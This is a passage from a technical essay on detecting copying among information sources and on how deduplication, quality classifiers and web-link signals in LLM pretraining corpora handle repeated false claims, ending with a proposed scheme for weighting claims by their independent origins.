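| Accuracy of sources | 79% | 1.1 |
| Copying | 83% | 28.3 |
| Accuracy and copying | 87% | 185.8 |
| Accuracy, copying and similar spellings | 89% | 197.5 |

Accounting for copying helped more than accounting for accuracy, and accounting for both helped most. Across the whole collection, the combined method's gain over the majority vote was probably smaller than the table suggests. The two methods disagreed on only 143 of the 1,263 books. When the researchers checked who wrote those 143 books, the combined method was right on 119, the vote on 15 and neither on 9. That is a net gain of 104 books, or about 8 percentage points, compared with 16 points in the sample.

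The program found that 508 of the 2,916 pairs of bookshops with at least ten books in common were probably dependent. Being copied often didn't mean that a shop was accurate. Caiman, the shop with the largest number of probable copiers, listed 1,024 books and had an estimated accuracy of 55%. A majority vote among the ten most copied shops was right only 58% of the time, less often than a vote among all the shops.

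The researchers checked the author lists but had no record of which shops had copied, so the 508 pairs are unconfirmed. Most of the majority's mistakes were omissions, with 23 of its lists missing an author. Two shops that habitually list only the first author would share such an error without copying, so the method may have discounted some shops for a shared habit. That discount would still be reasonable, because a shared habit makes their agreement less informative.

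A later comparison had mixed results. Attia Waguih and Berti-Équille (2014), in *Truth Discovery Algorithms*, reimplemented twelve methods, including several versions of the one Berti-Équille had helped develop. The table gives the percentage of correct answers among those accepted as true. The book figures are far higher than those in the original study because the two studies counted claims and errors differently.

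| Method | Books | Flights | Weather |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 98.0 | 82.1 | 63.1 |
| Copying only | 98.1 | 82.0 | 63.1 |
| Accuracy only | 98.1 | 79.2 | 64.4 |
| Accuracy and copying | 98.1 | 91.1 | 52.3 |

The flight data contained departure and arrival times and gates from 38 sources. Weighing sources by accuracy alone gave worse results than a majority vote, but adding copy detection improved those results by 12 points. One plausible reason is that copied errors had made some bad sources look accurate. On weather data, adding copy detection lowered the results by 12 points. Attia Waguih and Berti-Équille attribute the drop mainly to how similar weather data naturally is across sources.

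Attia Waguih and Berti-Équille found that the methods they tested on five real data sets had no clear benefit over majority voting once running time was taken into account. The best method for each data set gained about 3 percentage points over voting on average. They also generated thousands of artificial data sets and found that most methods did worse than random guessing when 80% of the sources were always wrong and there were few competing answers. However, these artificial sources didn't copy one another, so that part of the study provides little evidence of how well copy detection works when copying is common. Attia Waguih and Berti-Équille note that a majority vote can mislead when sources are dependent.

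### When agreement misleads the method

A copier that takes its answers from an accurate source is hard to detect. If the copier is right 97% of the time, with c = 0.8 and n = 5, each true answer it shares with another source multiplies the odds of copying by only 1.02, so it takes 28 such answers to double them. A single shared error multiplies the odds by more than 130. An accurate encyclopaedia and fifty websites that copy it may therefore look like fifty-one good independent sources.

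This does little harm when the encyclopaedia is right. But when it makes a rare mistake, all fifty copies repeat it, and each copy's vote counts almost in full. The mistake could in principle expose the copying, but only if the program identified it as a mistake, and agreement among fifty-one apparently reliable sources is a strong reason to accept it as true.

Popular misconceptions are also a problem, because the method assumes that all wrong answers are equally tempting. People who don't know the capital of Australia are much more likely to say Sydney than Ballarat. If there is only one tempting wrong answer, n is effectively 1. For a copier with an accuracy of 0.4, a shared error then multiplies the odds of copying by 1.5 instead of 6.9, which makes it weaker evidence than a shared truth. A program that kept n at 5 would wrongly flag many independent sources as copiers. Some versions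 of the method therefore account for how common each wrong answer is.

The best evidence that a misconception was copied may be an arbitrary mistake that appears with it. If two pages say that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon, the claim could easily have reached them separately. But if both also give the same wrong length for the wall, to the kilometre, they probably share an origin.

Sources can also agree for reasons other than copying. *Fusing Data with Correlations* (Pochampally, Das Sarma and colleagues, 2014) gives an example in which five programs extract facts from the Wikipedia page on Barack Obama. Three use similar rules and so make the same two mistakes, though none has copied another. A fourth reads the page's summary box instead of the main text, so it misses facts that the others find and finds some that they miss.

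Pochampally and colleagues measure such relationships directly. Each of the three similar programs finds four of the six true facts. If they were independent, all three would find the same fact about 30% of the time (0.67³), but they do so 50% of the time, so they are positively correlated. The program that reads the summary box overlaps with one of the others 33% of the time, less than the 45% expected by chance. Its failure to confirm a fact is therefore only weak evidence against that fact. Methods based on shared errors miss this negative correlation, and also miss sources that agree on true facts more often than chance.

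The new method did better than existing ones on three real data sets. But it needs estimates for whole groups of sources, and the number of possible groups doubles with each added source. Exact calculation soon becomes impossible, so the researchers also developed faster approximations.

The most serious failure occurs when the program starts from a false majority. Suppose it took the majority's answers in the five-source table to be true. Sources 3 and 4 would then seem to be right about all five researchers, Source 1 about two and Source 2 about one. Because Sources 3 and 4 would seem perfectly accurate, their agreement would not be evidence of copying. Sources 1 and 2 would appear to share two errors, so the formula would give a probability of about 0.81 that one had copied the other. The program would then discount them, although they are the two best sources.

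Dong and colleagues warn of this. To avoid it, their program looks for copying from the first round and allows that any shared answer may be false. That helps when copiers also share errors on questions where other sources disagree with them. It can't help when most of the independent sources also give the false answer, because the data then contain no sign that it is false.

### From small tables to the web

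Detecting copying by comparing every pair of sources is slow, because doubling the number of sources roughly quadruples the work. In tests by Attia Waguih and Berti-Équille, the methods that detect copying needed more than 90 minutes for 10,000 sources and 1,000 questions, while a majority vote needed about half a second.

*Scaling up Copy Detection* describes a program that avoids most of the comparisons. The program indexes which sources gave each answer and starts with the answers most likely to be false, since sharing these is the strongest evidence of copying. It ignores pairs that share nothing or only a few true answers, and it stops comparing a pair as soon as the result is clear. In the state capitals example, two shared errors are enough to identify one pair of copiers. After the second round, the program updates only what has changed. Together these steps made copy detection 100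 to 1,000 times faster, so a single server could compare thousands of sources in seconds.

In *Knowledge-Based Trust*, Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues at Google (2015) estimated the accuracy of websites from 2.8 billion facts that 16 extraction programs had found on more than 2 billion pages. Each fact is a triple of subject, attribute and value, such as "Barack Obama, nationality, USA". The extraction programs made far more mistakes than the websites did, and the researchers had to account for this because a naive method would count a program's misreading as the page's error.

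Their example has eight web pages and five extraction programs. Four of the pages say that Obama is American, two say that he is Kenyan and two don't mention his nationality. The programs misread some pages and produce twelve extractions for each nationality. Counting every combination of page and program as a separate source would give the two nationalities equal support.

The researchers first estimate which facts each page actually contains. For every extraction program, they estimate how often it finds a fact that is on the page (R) and how often it reports one that isn't (Q). A program that reports a fact adds ln(R/Q) to the evidence that the page contains it, and a program that doesn't report it adds ln((1 − R)/(1 − Q)), which is usually negative. The best program in the example has R = 0.99 and Q = 0.01, so it adds 4.6 when it reports a fact and −4.6 when it doesn't. One of the worst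 has R = Q = 0.17, so it adds nothing in either case.

On one of the Kenyan pages, only a poor program reported "USA", which adds 0.4. The better programs did not report it, which subtracts about 9.8, so the page almost certainly doesn't say "USA". Repeating this calculation for every page correctly identifies the four that say "USA" and the two that say "Kenya". The researchers then weigh the pages by accuracy, much as in the method for employers. If every page has an accuracy of 0.6 and there are ten false answers, the probability that Obama is American is 0.995. Their algorithm then revises its estimates of how reliable the pages and extraction programs are, and repeats the process.

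This produced accuracy scores for the about 119 million pages and 5.6 million websites from which the programs seemed to have extracted at least five facts correctly. The researchers checked ten facts from each of 100 websites with scores above 0.9 and considered 85 of the sites trustworthy. Most of the other 15 had too few nontrivial facts. Only 20 of the 85 had a high PageRank, a measure of popularity based on links. Of 15 popular gossip sites, 14 were in the top 15% by PageRank, but all 15 were in the bottom half by accuracy.

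The average squared error of the truth estimates fell from 0.105 to 0.054 when the researchers used Freebase, a database of facts, to set the sources' starting accuracies instead of giving every source the same value. Starting from known facts is one way to keep a false claim from being accepted because most sources repeat it. But the researchers also used Freebase to score the results, so the size of this improvement may be misleading.

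The scores do not account for copying. If one website takes its facts from another, the method counts both as independent support, which raises both their scores. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that some sites do this, and they describe detecting copying among billions of web sources as an open problem. Even 5.6 million websites form about 16 trillion pairs to compare. A group of agreeing websites could therefore score highly because they are accurate or because they share an origin.

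Coverage was also limited. Only 119 million pages, under 6% of the total, had usable scores, and more than a billion yielded only a single fact each. The facts were also restricted to a fixed list of attributes, such as nationality and date of birth. "Cracking your knuckles causes arthritis" doesn't fit such a list, nor does the claim that addiction is rare among patients who take opioids for years, which is wrong because it lacks a qualification. To detect copying of such claims, a program would first have to recognise different wordings of the same claim and decide which other claims conflict with it.

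A language model could do more of this reading than the extraction programs of 2014, but it might misread the same kind of sentence on two unrelated pages. The pages would then appear to share an error, and copy detection would treat that as evidence that one had copied the other. Separating reading errors from source errors, as *Knowledge-Based Trust* does, would therefore be at least as important as before.

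Writers also often report claims without asserting them. Attia Waguih and Berti-Équille point out that the methods they tested can't represent a source that denies a claim or attributes it to someone else. If a program missed the denial on a page debunking a myth, it would count the page as another source for the myth. It would also count the page as a probable copier if the page described the myth in the usual words.

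## What do present filtering and deduplication do to repeated claims?

Developers already delete a lot of repeated text before training a model. Their programs reliably find pages that copy one another almost word for word, but often miss pages that repeat a claim in different words. Many developers then filter the remaining pages with a classifier that reads one page at a time, so it cannot tell whether two pages took a claim from the same source.

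The evidence comes from open projects. Companies seldom publish how they build the corpora for their commercial models, which may differ.

### A false claim enters a pipeline

FineWeb, one of the best-documented open corpora, contains 15 trillion tokens. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) describes how a team at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and data, built it from 96 snapshots of the web that Common Crawl took between 2013 and 2024. Researchers were still using FineWeb's educational subset as a starting point in 2026.

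Suppose a travel magazine publishes a 500-word article containing the sentence "The Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon." Two hundred websites republish the article with trivial changes, 300 bloggers paste the sentence into their own posts, and 500 other writers repeat the claim in their own words. That makes 1,001 pages with one origin. Suppose also that 100 writers have each checked the claim and published a denial. The false version accounts for 91% of the pages on the question but only about 1% of the origins.

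The table shows what each stage of FineWeb's pipeline would do to the false pages.

| Stage | Tokens left | False pages that it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Basic filters | 36 trillion | Those on blocked sites, not in English, or garbled |
| Deduplication within each snapshot | 20 trillion | Republished articles, except one per snapshot |
| Formatting filters | 15 trillion | Those with many short, repeated or unpunctuated lines |
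| Educational classifier (FineWeb-Edu only) | 1.3 trillion | Those that don't look useful for teaching |

The basic and formatting filters check only a page's address and form. One, for example, deletes a page if at least 67% of its lines are shorter than 30 characters. A carelessly formatted page that corrects a myth is therefore more likely to be deleted than a polished article that repeats it.

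Deduplication is the only stage that compares pages with one another. In the example, if one snapshot contains all 1,001 false pages, deduplication removes 200 of them, and the false version's share of the pages falls from 91% to 89%.

### Why paraphrases survive

The simplest deduplication removes exact copies. A program computes a short fingerprint of each document, called a hash, and keeps one document for each fingerprint. Changing a single character changes the fingerprint, so the program would keep both an article and a republished copy with a new date at the top. Some pipelines instead look for exact matches between paragraphs or long strings of characters, which catches passages shared by otherwise different pages.

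FineWeb uses MinHash to find near-duplicates. The program lists every run of five consecutive words on each page. The similarity of two pages, s, is the number of runs they share divided by the number of different runs on the two pages combined. Calculating s for every pair of pages would take far too long, so MinHash estimates it from a few numbers per page. A hash function gives each run an effectively random number, and the program records the lowest number on each page. Two pages have the same lowest number with probability s, because each run on the two pages is equally likely to have the lowest number, and the pages match only if they share that run.

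Penedo and colleagues repeat this with 112 hash functions, which they divide into 14 groups of eight. Two pages count as duplicates if all eight numbers match in at least one group. The probability of this is

1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁴,

which comes to 98.8% for a similarity of 0.85, 77% for 0.75 and only about 5% for 0.5. The program also links duplicates into clusters, so if pages A and B both match page C, all three belong together. It then keeps one page from each cluster at random.

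This works well for the 200 republished articles but not for the other copies. A blog post that copies one sentence shares only a handful of five-word runs with the magazine article. Even two 500-word pages that share a 100-word paragraph have a similarity of only about 0.11.

Paraphrases overlap even less. "Astronauts on the Moon can see the Great Wall of China" shares only one five-word run, "the Great Wall of China", with the magazine's sentence. Together, the two sentences contain 12 different runs, so their similarity is 1/12, or about 0.08. If each sentence were a whole page, MinHash would match them about once in 30 million attempts.

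A denial can look more like the claim than a paraphrase does. "The Great Wall of China is not visible from the Moon" shares two of 11 runs with the original, a similarity of 0.18. If a website republished the 500-word article and corrected it by adding "not", the similarity of the two pages would be about 0.98. The program would almost certainly treat them as duplicates and might keep the false version and delete the corrected one.

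Embedding-based deduplication tries to compare meanings. A neural network converts each document into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for documents with similar content. One such method, SemDeDup, groups documents with similar embeddings and deletes those that are too close to another document in their group. This could catch a complete rewording of the magazine article. But an embedding summarises a whole document, so a holiday diary and an essay on spaceflight will probably have quite different embeddings even if both contain the Great Wall claim.

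If the method were strict enough to catch such pages, it would probably also delete pages worth keeping. Two journalists who separately checked the claim might write similar articles, and deleting one would discard independent evidence. Pages that assert a claim and pages that deny it may also have similar embeddings, since they share a subject and much of their vocabulary.

*DataComp-LM* (DCLM; Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) compared ways of selecting training data while keeping the model and training method fixed. SemDeDup slightly lowered the main score, from 27.5 to 27.1. This score averages 22 tasks, with 0 for guessing and 100 for perfect answers. The difference may be due to chance, because the researchers could not study in depth how much scores vary between training runs. The test also measured general ability, not whether models repeat misconceptions.

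### When removing more duplicates makes a model worse

Penedo and colleagues expected that removing duplicates across all 96 snapshots would work best. They started with the newest snapshot and worked backwards, deleting any page that resembled one they had already kept. This removed up to 90% of the text in the oldest snapshots and left 4 trillion tokens. Yet models with 1.7 billion parameters trained on a sample of this text did little better than models trained without deduplication.

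To find out why, the researchers took a snapshot from 2013 and trained one model on the 10% that the program had kept and another on text from the 90% it had removed. The model trained on the removed text did better. The kept text contained more advertisements, keyword lists and badly formatted pages. This is probably because good pages often stay online for years, so the program kept a newer copy and deleted the 2013 one. Much of what remained from 2013 would then have been text that no later snapshot contained.

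Deduplicating each snapshot separately left 20 trillion tokens and produced much better models. Penedo and colleagues suspect that most of the benefit comes from removing clusters of hundreds of thousands of copies, and that removing small clusters can do harm. They also tried four milder ways of removing duplicates across snapshots, one that kept a single page for each web address and three that removed repeated lines. All four gave worse results than separate deduplication alone.

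This choice means that a page can appear in the corpus up to 96 times, depending on how many snapshots include it. That may favor old myths over recent corrections. Suppose that each of the 801 false pages left after deduplication appears in 40 snapshots, and each of the 100 newer denials appears in ten. The false version's share of the copies then rises from 89% to 97% without any new pages about the wall.

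Penedo and colleagues' eight benchmarks cover subjects such as common sense, school science and academic knowledge, and none of them tests for popular misconceptions. A model trained on a corpus that keeps the old copies could therefore score higher and still be more likely to repeat the myth. The models were also trained on at most 350 billion tokens, a small sample of the corpus, so their training data contained fewer repetitions than the full corpus. The researchers illustrated this problem with an imaginary corpus of 100 identical snapshots. In a billion-token sample of that corpus, almost every document appeared only once.

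### Recording repetition instead of deleting it

A developer who keeps duplicates up to some limit in effect decides to give frequent pages more weight. Nijkamp, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *xGen-small Technical Report*, argue that developers should make this decision openly. When they built the corpus for two small language models at the software company Salesforce, they recorded how often each document occurred and later used the count to help decide how much to sample it. They also kept several versions from each cluster of near-duplicates, so that repeated training on a good document could use different wordings.

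Two of the recorded signals, longevity and breadth, are especially relevant to repeated claims. Longevity is the number of Common Crawl snapshots that contain a document, and breadth is the number of different domains on which it appears. Nijkamp and colleagues say that frequent documents are often of higher quality. They base this on their own experiments, whose results they do not show, and acknowledge that published evidence is limited. They report that their larger model scored 48.6% on TruthfulQA, compared with 45.2% for Llama 3.1-8B and 56.4% for Qwen2.5-7B. These models differ in many ways, so the comparison does not show the effect of longevity or breadth.

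Breadth measures how many domains carry nearly the same text, usually because of copying, and not how many independent sources support a claim. A news agency report that 500 newspapers print has a breadth of about 500 but only one origin. Two laboratories that measure the same thing and describe it in their own words produce two documents, each with a breadth of one. A developer who gave more weight to breadth would favour the agency report over the two independent measurements. Someone who controls many websites, as the Pravda network's operators do, can also increase breadth at will.

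Breadth could still be some evidence of accuracy if the people who republished a text resemble Coady's discerning followers. But the number of domains doesn't show whether an editor chose the text or a program copied it. Longevity is similarly ambiguous, since a page may stay online because people find it reliable or because its owner has forgotten it.

In *Scalable Frequency- and Length-Aware Subdocument Deduplication for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) at the Chinese company Tencent count how often each passage appears in the entire corpus and use that count to decide how many copies to keep. They had noticed that the most frequent passages were mostly menus, copyright notices and advertisements, while passages with only a few copies were more often quotations or ordinary prose.

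The program splits documents at line breaks and the ends of sentences and merges very short pieces with the text that follows. It then counts exact matches. For a passage with C copies and a length of L characters, the number of copies to keep is

1 + (C × 0.97^(C − 1) − 1) × (1 − L/512),

rounded up. Passages of 512 characters or more keep one copy. For a sentence of 120 characters, the formula gives:

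| Copies in the corpus | Copies to keep |
|---|---|
| 2 | 2 |
| 10 | 7 |
| 33 | 10 |
| 100 | 4 |
| 1,000 | 1 |

To avoid leaving many gaps in documents, the program deletes a stretch of surplus passages only if the stretch is at least 100 characters long. "The Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon." has 49 characters, so if a blogger pastes it between two original sentences, the program keeps it no matter how many other pages contain it. The program also keeps paraphrases, because it requires exact matches.

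The program requires passages to match exactly except for numbers such as dates, prices and statistics, which it replaces with a placeholder before comparing passages. This lets it recognise page templates that differ only in their figures. Two passages that differ only in the length they give for the Great Wall therefore count as copies, and the program may delete the one with the right number. It may also delete a wrong number that would have revealed copying because several passages shared it.

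Wang and colleagues tested the method by training 30-billion-parameter models on different versions of FineWeb-Edu. The table shows average scores on eight benchmarks and separate scores on Natural Questions and TriviaQA, which test factual knowledge.

| Deduplication added to FineWeb-Edu | Average | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.89 | 25.87 | 78.75 |
| Near-duplicate documents | 51.51 | 27.65 | 77.92 |
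| The same, then all but one copy of each repeated passage | 52.14 | 24.32 | 77.36 |
| The same, then passages by frequency and length | 52.90 | 28.14 | 78.89 |

Compared with removing only near-duplicate documents, keeping one copy of each passage raised the average score across eight benchmarks but lowered both scores for factual knowledge. This would make sense if models recall facts better when they see them more often, as Kandpal and colleagues found. A developer who removed every repetition to weaken myths might therefore weaken the model's recall of true facts too. The differences are small, however, and an established method that removes repeated strings scored 52.79 on average, almost as high as the new method. None of the benchmarks tests whether models repeat misconceptions.

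### How quality classifiers choose pages

To make FineWeb-Edu, Penedo and colleagues had Llama 3, a large model from Meta, score 460,000 web pages for educational value on a scale from 0 to 5. They used most of these scores to train a much smaller model that predicts the score from a page's embedding. They then scored all of FineWeb with the smaller model and kept pages with a score of 3 or more, about 9% of the text. Training on these pages instead of all of FineWeb raised accuracy from 33% to 37% on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, and from 46% to 57% on ARC, a test of school science.

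Under its instructions, Llama 3 gives a page points for relevance to the school curriculum, coherence, a clear style and suitability for young pupils, but not for accuracy. It might still have marked down a lesson that contained an obvious error, but not one that contained a myth it had learned. A model that predicts scores from the embedding of a whole page is also unlikely to detect one false sentence in a good lesson.

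Li and colleagues used a program called fastText to train their classifier on about 400,000 documents. Half were random web pages, used as bad examples. The good examples were instructions with answers, and popular posts from a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms. The classifier learned which words and pairs of words distinguish the good examples from the bad. The researchers then kept the 10% of web pages that most resembled the good examples.

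This scored 41.0 on the 22 tasks, against 35.7 when Wikipedia supplied the good examples. In a smaller model, replacing a third of the selected web text with text from reputable sources (Wikipedia, books, scientific papers, code and a question-and-answer site) also lowered the score, from 31.1 to 29.9. Developers who optimise for such benchmarks have little reason to prefer sources that check their facts. A confident, simple explanation of why the Great Wall is visible from the Moon has the style of the good examples, and the classifier has no information about whether it is true.

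Better training examples could make a classifier more sensitive to accuracy, but they couldn't make its score measure independence. Suppose pages A and B make the same claim, and the words on page B would be the same whether its author checked the claim with an astronaut or copied it from A. A classifier that reads only page B must give it the same score either way, even though the page adds evidence for the claim only if the author checked it. The score also stays the same whether page B is the only page with the claim or one of a thousand.

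A classifier could learn to favour pages with hints of original work, such as a named witness or a description of a measurement. But it still couldn't tell whether fifty pages that mention a witness all rely on the same one, because that requires comparing the pages.

### What links between websites add

A web page's links do carry information about how it relates to other pages. Badoni, Chen and Wang (2026), in *Hubs or Fringes*, use them to select training data with a method called WebGraphMix. They took a map of 13.9 million hosts, such as en.wikipedia.org, and the 440 million links between them. For each host v they calculated its betweenness centrality,

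c(v) = Σ σ(s, t | v) / σ(s, t),

where σ(s, t) is the number of shortest chains of links from host s to host t, and σ(s, t | v) is the number of those that pass through v. The sum covers all pairs of other hosts. A host has a high score if people who follow the shortest routes between other sites would often pass through it. Every document on a host receives the host's score.

The researchers trained models with 1.4 billion parameters on 28 billion tokens that they had selected in different ways, and tested them on 23 tasks.

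| Training data | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Uniform sample | 39.8 |
| Central hosts only | 39.4 |
| Peripheral hosts only | 40.0 |
| Central and peripheral hosts, 1:1 | 41.4 |
| Highest PageRank-like scores | 39.6 |
| DCLM quality classifier | 42.3 |
| Central and peripheral hosts, 1:1, with the classifier | 43.8 |

Badoni and colleagues conclude that central and peripheral hosts teach a model different things, but the support for this is modest. More than half of the 1.6-point gain from mixing comes from three tasks, which involve everyday common sense, matching brackets and logic puzzles from a law school admission test. In models with 412 million parameters, the same 1:1 mixture scored 31.5%, below the 32.5% for a uniform sample. The researchers also tried several mixtures and reported the best, which tends to exaggerate an effect. The benefit of combining links with the classifier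 looks more reliable, since all 18 combinations they reported for the larger model beat the classifier alone.

None of the 23 tasks targets popular misconceptions, though individual questions may touch on one. The closest are tests of factual knowledge, such as questions from the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. On these, the 1:1 mixture scored 13.0%, compared with 15.3% for the uniform sample. Training on central hosts does not seem to improve factual knowledge either. Across the six tasks that Badoni and colleagues class as science and factual knowledge, models trained only on central hosts averaged 33.9%, compared with 34.2% for the uniform sample and 35.4% for peripheral hosts alone.

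The three most central hosts are Facebook, Google and YouTube, and every post or video on them has the same score whether it spreads a myth or debunks one. Many sites link to Facebook only because they have a page there. Popular sites also tend to have high PageRank, as the gossip sites in Google's study did. When Li and colleagues kept the 20% of pages with the highest PageRank, their benchmark score fell from 27.5 to 26.1.

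Centrality can't distinguish links that recommend a page from links that advertise or ridicule it, and it is also a poor indicator of copying. If a blogger copies the Great Wall claim from Wikipedia without credit, no link connects the two pages. The blog may be peripheral and Wikipedia central, and a 1:1 mixture would then include the claim from both as if they were independent sources.

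## How could a corpus be weighted by independent support?

A developer could use mostly existing methods to build a pipeline that counts the independent origins of claims. The pipeline would extract the claims from each document, group different wordings of the same claim, identify which documents assert or deny it, estimate how many independent origins each side has, and convert those estimates into training weights. Researchers have tested most of these steps separately, usually for fact-checking or web search.

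Nobody seems to have trained a model with all of these parts together. Searches in October 2026 of preprints from June 2025 onwards found no training run that weighted claims by independent support, although a company could have tried one without publishing it. The pipeline as a whole is therefore a proposal, and the error rates of its parts were measured on other tasks.

### Extracting the claims

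Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, present Claimify, which uses a language model to extract claims from a text sentence by sentence. The model discards sentences that contain nothing checkable or whose meaning remains unclear in context, and splits the rest into claims that make sense on their own. Metropolitansky and Larson ran it with GPT-4o on 396 answers from Microsoft's Copilot. About 99% of the extracted claims followed from the text, and the claims covered 87.6% of its checkable information.

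A claim can follow from a text and still mislead once it stands alone. A program might extract "John Smith supports government regulations" from a sentence about a podcast on electric vehicles, and a fact-checker might then find that Smith opposes regulation of something else. To measure this problem, Metropolitansky and Larson added the missing context to extracted claims and checked both versions against search results. The context changed the verdict for about 12% of the claims extracted by Claimify. If a program lost the word "hospitalized" when extracting a claim from Porter and Jick's letter on addiction, it would treat the letter as support for a broader claim than Porter and Jick made.

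Bai, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *AutoSchemaKG*, extracted facts from ordinary web text, and on a much larger scale. They ran Llama-3-8B on more than 50 million passages, 35 million of them from Common Crawl. The program recorded events as well as relations between named things, so it could handle claims that don't fit a fixed list of attributes. To test how much of the passages' content it had kept, they had a model answer questions about the web passages. The model answered 77% correctly when given only the relations and 96% when also given the events, compared with 97% when given the full passages. A second language model judged that at least 95% of the facts extracted from web text were correct and that the program had found 85–93% of the facts in that text.

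A curator should probably prefer an extractor that skips doubtful sentences. *Peerify* (2026), a benchmark for checking claims in peer reviews, points out that a missed claim only reduces coverage, while a badly formed one causes errors in later steps. In a training corpus, a skipped sentence would keep its ordinary weight.

### Grouping wordings and reading who asserts what

Panchendrarajan and Zubiaga (2026), in *Claim2Vec*, trained an embedding model on 28,000 pairs of claims that mean nearly the same thing, many of them in different languages. A clustering program then grouped claims with similar embeddings. The researchers scored the groups with the adjusted Rand index, which is about 0 for random grouping and 1 for perfect grouping. The method scored 0.91 and 0.76 on two sets of about 1,200 claims, but only about 0.63 on a set of 42,400, which is still far smaller than the billions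 of claims a web corpus would contain.

Splitting one claim into several groups hides how often it appears and may separate copies from their origin, while merging different claims mixes up their evidence. Claim2Vec aims to group claims that the same fact-check can settle, which can include a claim and its denial. *What and Whose Knowledge?* (2025) uses a stricter test, in which two claims match only if each implies the other, so "visible from the Moon" and "not visible from the Moon" would stay apart.

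The program must also judge whether each document supports the claim. In *DECOMPOSERL*, Roy Dipta, Padia and Ferraro (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to decide whether a text supports or refutes a claim. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracies on supported and refuted claims, was 86.3% on benchmarks like those it had trained on and 69.8% on others. Guessing would give 50%.

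Quotations are harder still to label. In "Trurit Inc. said it is phasing out legacy routers", the author vouches only that the company said this. In *Zero-Shot Belief*, Murzaku and Rambow (2025) asked seven language models to label who presents what as fact in such sentences. They scored the models with F1, which combines the share of a model's labels that are right with the share of the right labels that it finds. The best score was 78.9% for what the author presents as fact, but only 25.3% for what quoted people and organisations present as fact. Some of the errors came from failing to spot the event being described, and newer models may do better. Quotations are especially useful to a curator because they often name the source of a claim.

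Taking a majority vote among several models may help less than it seems. *Judgement in the Age of Jev* (2026) describes an experiment by Kohli in which nine language models judged whether one sentence follows from another. Their errors overlapped so much that the nine votes carried about as much information as two independent ones.

### Finding the origins

After sorting the documents by what they assert, the program could look for signs of which ones copied from others. Dates rule out some copying, since a page can't have copied a claim from one that didn't yet exist, but web pages often show when they were last updated instead of when they were first published. Links and citations show where some pages got their claims. For pages that name no source, the program would enter shared wording and shared errors into a copy-detection formula to estimate the probability that one page copied another.

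Neural networks can find shared wording better than hashing does. *Noise-Robust De-Duplication at Scale* (2022) tested methods on noisy copies of texts. A neural method scored 0.915 on the adjusted Rand index, and hashing scored 0.737. An off-the-shelf network designed to compare meanings scored only 0.70, so the pipeline would need one model to group claims by meaning and another to recognise copied text.

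A matching number is weak evidence that a claim came from a particular source. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) examined numbers in papers written by AI research agents. A check that only looked for the same value in the supposed source accepted 87% of the claims that had the wrong source or none. A stricter program that also scored other signs of origin certified 85 of 211 claims, and 78 of those 85 were correct. A curator could use a program like this to confirm some links, but would have to leave many undecided.

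Zhao, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents*, trained a small model to judge how well an answer uses its sources. One of its tasks is to decide whether the cited pages trace back to at least two independent origins. The model chose the correct overall verdict from seven options in 83.9% of 1,160 test cases, but that figure also covers easier steps, such as noticing that an answer has no citations. Zhao and colleagues also found that Tencent's search assistant cited several pages with the same origin in 33.2% of 256 answers that had already passed a check for correctness.

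These results come from sets of a few pages or from text with known copies. No one seems to have published how accurately a program can count the origins of a claim that appears on a thousand ordinary web pages.

### Turning origins into weights

If k documents share an origin and their errors have the correlation ρ, dividing their effective number equally among them gives each document the weight

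1 / (1 + (k − 1)ρ).

For 333 exact copies, ρ is 1 and each copy gets a weight of 1/333, so the group counts as one document. If some of the writers checked the claim and ρ is 0.9, the group counts as 1.11 documents.

*Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) calculates how much weight partly dependent reports deserve when a question has a yes-or-no answer. In its model, each source issues three reports, each right 65% of the time. When the correlation between errors (ρ) is 0.3, three agreeing reports are worth 1.70 independent ones, while the formula for the effective number gives 1.88. When ρ is 0.6, the figures are 1.27 and 1.36. The formula therefore slightly overstates the weight here, but its error is small compared with the uncertainty about ρ.

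Counting only the earliest report from each source can do more harm. If the three reports are independent, this rule misestimates the claim's probability by about 21 percentage points (root-mean-square error). It is exact only if the reports are copies. Giving each source one vote, decided by the majority of its reports, reduces the error to about 14 points. If pages descended from one origin disagree, a curator should therefore read more than the earliest one.

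*Grading the Narrators* (2026) describes a system that upgrades a weakly supported claim if an independent chain of sources confirms it. The system borrows from the Islamic scholarship that judges a saying of the Prophet by the chain of people who passed it on. It correctly made no upgrade in eight control cases, including one where the two chains shared an upstream source. The paper describes one of its main experiments as a check of the mechanics, not a clean test of independence. The system grades stored claims but does not train a model on them.

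### An example with three origins and twelve

Suppose a myth appears in 1,000 documents from 3 origins, and its correction appears in 40 documents from 12 origins. The table shows how the odds depend on what the program counts. The last two rows assume that errors correlate at 0.1 even between separate origins, perhaps because their authors read the same textbooks.

| What the program counts | Myth | Correction | Odds for the myth | Myth's share |
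|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | 1,000 | 40 | 25 to 1 | 96% |
| Origins, counted correctly | 3 | 12 | 1 to 4 | 20% |
| Origins, with 30 wrongly counted for the myth | 30 | 12 | 2.5 to 1 | 71% |
| Correct origins, correlation 0.1 | 2.5 | 5.7 | 1 to 2.3 | 30% |
| Wrong count of 30, correlation 0.1 | 7.7 | 5.7 | 1.3 to 1 | 57% |

To produce odds of 1:4 without changing the corrections, the curator would make the 1,000 myth documents count as 10, an average weight of 0.01 each. If the program finds 30 origins for the myth, the documents count as 100 instead. This weighting reduces the myth's advantage from 25:1 to 2.5:1, but a chatbot that gives its most likely answer would still repeat the myth.

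A small error rate can make 3 origins look like 30. Suppose the program fails to connect a share m of the copies to their groups and counts each one as a new origin. The myth then seems to have 3 + 997m origins and the correction 12 + 28m. The two counts are equal when m is about 0.9%, and the myth's count reaches 30 when m is about 2.7%. A popular myth has far more copies than its correction, so more of them are likely to be miscounted as origins.

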